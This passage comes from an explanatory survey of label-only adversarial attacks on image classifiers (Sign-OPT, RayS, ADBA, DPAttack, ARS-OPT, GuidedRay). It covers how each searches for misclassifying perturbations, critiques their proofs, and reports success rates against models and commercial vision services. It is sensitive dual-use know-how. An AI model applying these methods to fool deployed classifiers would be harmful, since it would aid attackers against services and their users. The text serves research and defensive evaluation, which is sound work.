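Most of OPT's queries go into binary searches. Sign-OPT, which Cheng and other colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids most of them by asking only whether a small turn of the ray makes the distance longer or shorter. It measures $g(\theta)$ once, goes the same distance along the new ray and queries the label there:

$$\text{sign}\big(g(\theta + \epsilon u) - g(\theta)\big) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the label at distance } g(\theta) \text{ along } \theta + \epsilon u \text{ is wrong} \\ +1 & \text{if it is correct} \end{cases}$$

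In the example, the distance to the boundary along (−1, 0) is 0.4. Moving 0.4 along (−1, 0.1) leads to about (0.602, 0.640), which has the label B, so the distance in that direction is shorter. Moving 0.4 along (−1, −0.1) leads to (0.602, 0.560), which still has the label A, so that distance is longer. Sign-OPT multiplies each random vector by its sign, adds the results and turns the ray in the direction opposite to the sum. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 200 as the usual number of random vectors.

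As with HopSkipJump's estimate, ignoring the size of each slope costs little accuracy. For $q$ perpendicular directions in an image with $d$ values, Xu and colleagues derive the expected squared cosine between the sign-based estimate and the true gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2] = \frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1) + 1\right)$$

With exact slopes, it would be $q/d$. A sign takes one query, while an exact slope requires a binary search, so an attacker with a limited number of queries does better to collect more signs.

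### Searching the corners without a gradient

RayS, which Chen and Gu introduced in 2020, doesn't estimate a gradient. It searches only vectors $v$ in which each entry is −1 or +1, and it measures each distance in the $L_\infty$ norm. These vectors point to the corners of the cube that an $L_\infty$ budget allows. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *ADBA*, write that earlier work proved that the best perturbation lies at a corner. Liu and colleagues more cautiously call this an empirical observation. The best perturbation is certain to lie at a corner only if the relevant score differences are linear.

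The search starts with every entry at +1. It flips the signs of a block of entries, keeps the flip if it shortens the distance, and moves to the next block. After a full pass, it halves the blocks. For the two-pixel image, the first direction is (1, 1), which never reaches class B. Flipping both entries gives (−1, −1), which doesn't reach it either. With blocks of one pixel, flipping the first entry gives (−1, 1), whose $L_\infty$ distance is 0.2, the smallest possible. That direction is also the sign of (−3, 3), the gradient of $z_B - z_A$.

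RayS measures distances by binary search. ADBA uses fewer queries by comparing two directions without measuring either distance precisely. It flips two neighbouring blocks separately and tests both new directions at the best radius found so far. If neither changes the label, it rejects both. If only one does, it keeps that one. If both do, it tries smaller radii until it finds one at which only one direction changes the label. A version that chooses the radii from the typical distribution of distances needs four queries on average to separate a pair. ADBA doesn't compare the direction it keeps with the old one, because Wang and colleagues found that doing so took too many queries for very little improvement.

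### The link to the gradient sign

A short calculation shows what these searches are looking for. If the scores are linear and class $k$ is the wrong class that the ray reaches first, the distance along $v$ is

$$g(v) = \frac{z_y(x) - z_k(x)}{\nabla_x(z_k - z_y) \cdot v}$$

The numerator is the same for every $v$, so the shortest ray towards class $k$ is the one that raises the score difference fastest. The fast gradient sign method would step in the same direction if its objective were the score difference.

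Liu and colleagues claim that sign-flipping searches approach the gradient sign in deep networks too, given enough queries. Their first theorem concerns blind guessing. Suppose an attacker draws $m$ random corners for an image with $n$ values. At least one of them has a cosine of $\zeta$ or more with the gradient, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if

$$m \geq \ln(1/\delta)\, e^{C n \zeta^2}$$

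for some constant $C \geq 1$. For a CIFAR-10 image, with $C = 1$, a cosine of 0.1 and a probability of 50%, this comes to about $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ queries. That many queries would be enough under the bound, but the attacker may need far fewer, because the proof drops a factor of 1/2 from the exponent. A normal approximation gives about 50 million, which is still hopeless. The reward would also be small. If the gradient's entries follow a normal distribution, its sign vector has a cosine of about 0.8 with it, so a direction with a cosine of 0.1 needs a budget about eight times larger to raise a linear objective by the same amount.

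Searching in blocks makes the problem manageable because neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients. The second theorem concerns this form of RayS. If $v^*$ is the final direction and $G_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the size of any gradient entry, then

$$\text{sign}(\nabla_x L) \cdot v^* \geq \frac{\|\nabla_x L\|_1}{G_{\max}}\,(1 - \omega)$$

where $\omega$ adds up the errors made in choosing blocks, relative to the total size of the gradient. The proof assumes that the loss is locally close to linear, that the boundary is locally flat and that RayS chooses nearly the best block in every round. The last assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion. The bound can also be weak. If the largest entry is 20 times the average, then even with no errors it guarantees only that 52.5% of the signs agree, compared with 50% for a random guess.

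The proof also relies on a doubtful assumption. It measures a block's influence by summing the absolute values of its gradient entries, and assumes that the change in loss increases with this sum. But flipping a block changes the loss by a signed sum, in which entries can cancel. In the two-pixel example, the gradient of the score difference is (−3, 3), so the block containing both pixels has an influence of 6, yet changing (1, 1) to (−1, −1) doesn't change the difference. Liu and colleagues know about this cancellation and designed their own attack to avoid it.

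### Success rates at fixed budgets

That attack, DPAttack, starts with a pattern instead of a uniform vector. It splits the image into small square blocks and measures how strongly each spatial frequency varies between them. It then generates random noise with the same mixture of frequencies and takes the sign of each value, without querying the model. The search treats each run of equal signs as a unit, so for an ImageNet picture it handles between 6,000 and 20,000 units instead of about 150,000 entries.

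Liu and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, using 200 ImageNet images per budget and an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps. The table shows each attack's success rate.

| Queries allowed | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
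| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Much of DPAttack's lead comes from its starting pattern. A version with a fixed block size succeeded on 37% of images within 10 queries, before the search had done much. But the pattern doesn't help every search. With 500 queries on an adversarially trained network, ADBA's search succeeded on 45.0% of images when it started from the uniform vector and 37.0% when it started from DPAttack's direction. DPAttack's own search succeeded on 50.5% from that same direction.

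### Momentum and borrowed gradients

Xu and colleagues returned to smooth directions and $L_2$ distances in December 2025. Their attack, ARS-OPT, estimates the slope of $g$ with signs, as Sign-OPT does, but adds momentum. The attack uses past movement to predict where the search is heading and estimates the slope there instead of at the current direction.

They prove that the remaining error of an idealised version shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$ after $T$ iterations, compared with $(\ln T)/T$ for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that $g$ is convex. But $g$ depends only on the direction of $\theta$, and such a function can't be convex unless it is constant. In the two-pixel example, $g$ is 0.283 at (−1, 1) and 0.4 at (−10, 0). Convexity would require $g$ to be at most 0.341 at the midpoint (−5.5, 0.5), but it is 0.368. The proof therefore doesn't apply to $g$, and the evidence for momentum comes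 from the experiments.

The next table shows mean $L_2$ distances for 1,000 ImageNet images on two networks, after 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones.

| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin, untargeted | Swin, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 16.28 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | 9.30 | 12.69 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| ARS-OPT, coarse patterns | 3.92 | 7.38 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
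| PARS-OPT, two substitute networks | 3.05 | 12.32 | 3.23 | 6.90 |

Momentum helped greatly on the Swin Transformer but made the untargeted attack on Inception-v4 slightly worse. Drawing the random vectors from coarse 56 × 56 patterns improved all four results, which again suggests that reducing the number of dimensions matters at least as much as the optimisation method.

PARS-OPT uses gradients from networks that the attacker owns. It finds the boundary of a substitute network along the current ray, differentiates that network's score margin there, and tests the resulting direction on the target. On CLIP, a model that matches images with text, it succeeded on 78.8% of images within 10,000 queries, compared with 30.7% for ARS-OPT and 19.4% for Sign-OPT. The attacker saw only CLIP's labels but could use the scores of two other networks.

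### When most rays never reach the target

Distance can fail as a score in targeted attacks. If class C is the target in the two-pixel example and ties go to A, $g$ is infinite along every ray, so the attacker has no slope to follow, just as with the label.

Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured in *GuidedRay* how often a ray reaches the target class in real networks when the search uses only vectors of plus and minus ones. They took the sign of the difference between the original image and another image, and tested 200 points along the ray in that direction. When the other image came from a random class other than the target, the ray reached the target class in 21.5% of cases on CIFAR-10, 3.6% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on ImageNet. When it came from the target class, the figures were 38.7%, 11.9% and 10.1%.

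Their attack, published in September 2026, therefore uses its first queries to look for any ray with a finite distance. It alters a picture of the target class by adding noise, rotating, cropping or recolouring it, and uses the signs of the difference from the original as the ray's direction. It then tests each ray with a single query, at a point as far from the original in $L_2$ distance as the altered picture is. This test may reject a usable ray, but it takes only one query. Once a ray passes, the attack switches to the RayS search. The table gives success rates after 5,000 queries, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.03 for the CIFAR datasets and 0.2 for ImageNet.

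| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 8.0% | 1.3% | 6.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 51.8% | 16.6% | 35.5% |
| RayS | 38.9% | 3.0% | 0% |
| GuidedRay | 81.0% | 30.4% | 40.2% |

The ImageNet limit allows changes of 51 brightness steps, which people would easily notice, yet GuidedRay still failed on most images when given one picture of the target class. Giving it 30 pictures raised its success rate to 77.4%. RayS had no picture of the target class, so the comparison between the two methods partly measures the value of that extra information.

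### What a defender gains by hiding scores

Hiding the scores increases the number of queries an attack needs, but the increase has become small for some attacks. In 2018, the label-only targeted attack of Ilyas and colleagues took a median of 2.7 million queries. In 2026, DPAttack succeeded on 97.5% of images within 1,000 queries, although its attacks were untargeted, which is an easier task. At the rate Google's service allowed in 2019, 1,000 queries would take about half a minute. Liu and colleagues also tested commercial services at the limit of 0.05. On Google's, ADBA had a success rate of 53%, while DPAttack had a success rate of 100% and took a median of 21 queries per success.

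Targeted attacks with small changes remain much harder, so hiding scores still gives some protection against an attacker who needs a particular wrong label and has few queries. It gives less against one with good substitute networks and none against one who obtains the weights.

Moving the boundary has a much larger effect. Yuan and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and two networks of the same design, one trained with adversarial training and the other with its variant TRADES. Using only labels, GuidedRay reached the target within 5,000 queries on 81.0% of images for the ordinary network and 5.7% for each of the other two. The attack may have missed adversarial examples for some of the remaining images, but hidden scores can't explain the difference, because the scores were hidden for all three networks.

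Developers who hide scores from users still have good reason to use them in their own tests. A developer who tested ResNet-50 using ADBA with a limit of 50 queries would have found that 77.5% of images resisted the attack. With DPAttack and the same limit, the figure would have been 45%. With 5,000 queries, either attack would have reduced it to zero.
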